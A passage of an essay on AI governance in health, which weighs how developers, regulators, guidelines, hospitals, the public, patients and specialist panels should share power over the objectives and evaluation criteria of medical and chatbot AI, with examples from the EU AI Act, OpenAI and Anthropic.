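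These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and in August 2027 to AI in medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Developers of new general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025, and must give their documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks.

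The Act requires developers to explain their choice of objective and manage the resulting risks. It doesn't require them to involve doctors or patients in that choice. The technical documentation is for regulators, so a patient can't simply ask to read it.

### Guidelines, hospitals and the public

A developer could take its criteria from professional guidelines instead of having its own staff invent them, but it would still have to choose between guidelines that conflict, and might not notice that it was choosing. For example, in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 at average risk of breast cancer. The American College of Radiology recommends one every year from the age of 40. An answer advising a mammogram every two years would score well on a rubric based on the Task Force's guideline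 and lose marks on one based on the College's.

Guidelines also bind developers less than they bind doctors. A doctor who ignores a guideline may have to justify the decision to a court or a licensing board, but a developer usually doesn't have to justify leaving it out of a rubric unless a contract or regulator requires it.

Hospitals can change the objective only for themselves. The radiologists who reclassified enlarged hearts as normal did so only for their own department, and the tool's developer could keep training it to flag enlarged hearts for everyone else. A hospital has more influence if many others want the same change, because the developer then has a commercial reason to make it.

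OpenAI had about 1,000 members of the public review its models' behaviour and some proposed rules, and it changed parts of the Model Spec as a result, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. The group wasn't representative of the wider public. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". The review gave participants some influence, but only as advisers, since OpenAI chose which of their suggestions to adopt.

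Anthropic went further in a 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained a model on the principles that won broad support. The researchers removed duplicates and reworded the statements so that a model could apply them, but the public had largely decided what this model should aim for. The model was built for research, not as a product. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the list for its product, Claude 3. The public's role in the product was again advisory, since it would have had authority in Coyne's sense only if Anthropic had agreed in advance to accept the result.

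Patients have less say than specialists or the public in most of these arrangements. Patients supplied the pain scores that the knee network was trained to predict, but the researchers chose pain as the target. A patient might have chosen the ability to climb stairs instead.

### Whether specialists should have more power

The best argument for giving specialists more power is that they can foresee harms. The well-being council warned about emotional dependence months before OpenAI said it needed to study it. Specialists also have less to gain from a risky product. According to the Journal's report, Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, and the council's members had no obvious stake in either.

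Professional duty is a weaker argument than it first appears. Unlike a product manager, a doctor can lose a licence for harming a patient. But a doctor's strongest duties are to patients, and the people whose anonymous conversations a doctor rates usually aren't that doctor's patients. A doctor who worked under a confidentiality agreement on a project with a codename might not know which product to warn people about.

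Developers can reply that they are responsible for the results. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths. The plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, not the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies, and it seems unfair to let people make decisions whose consequences fall on somebody else. This is a reasonable objection to letting a panel decide everything, but a poor one to letting it block a plan, because drug companies are responsible for their drugs and still can't sell them without approval.

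A more serious problem with a veto is that its holders may refuse too much. If a chatbot talks to a suicidal person and that person dies, the panel that approved it will be blamed. If the panel instead requires the chatbot to give a phone number and end the conversation, nobody can identify the people a longer conversation would have helped. So psychiatrists who might otherwise accept some risk would have a reason to choose the phone number.

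Professions also have interests of their own. AGMAI wants AI companies to stop some of their research and to pay for mathematicians to study the rest, which would benefit its members' profession. Radiologists earn money from mammograms and also see cancers that earlier screening might have caught, and either could make annual screening look sensible to them. These interests don't make their advice wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence and to avoid giving one profession sole control. AGMAI seems to recognise the problem, since it wants existing non-profit institutions, rather than the companies or AGMAI itself, to decide which projects get the companies' money.

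Specialists also do not speak for the people they treat. The council's opinion deserved a great deal of weight on the largely factual questions about the erotic mode, such as how many teenagers would get past the age check and how often users become dependent on a chatbot. But its eight experts have no better claim than Altman to decide whether adults should be free to take a small risk of dependence. Altman himself wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

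It would make sense to divide the power along the same line. A panel of pharmacists could have a veto over the criteria for drug doses, where a mistake can kill. On questions such as how hard a chatbot should push a lonely user towards other people, patients and ordinary users should advise alongside the clinicians. The developer could keep the final decision on these questions if it had to publish the advice and its reasons for rejecting it. Publishing them would be a small burden. If OpenAI had published the council's objection in January with its own reply, parents could have read both while the company was still building the feature.
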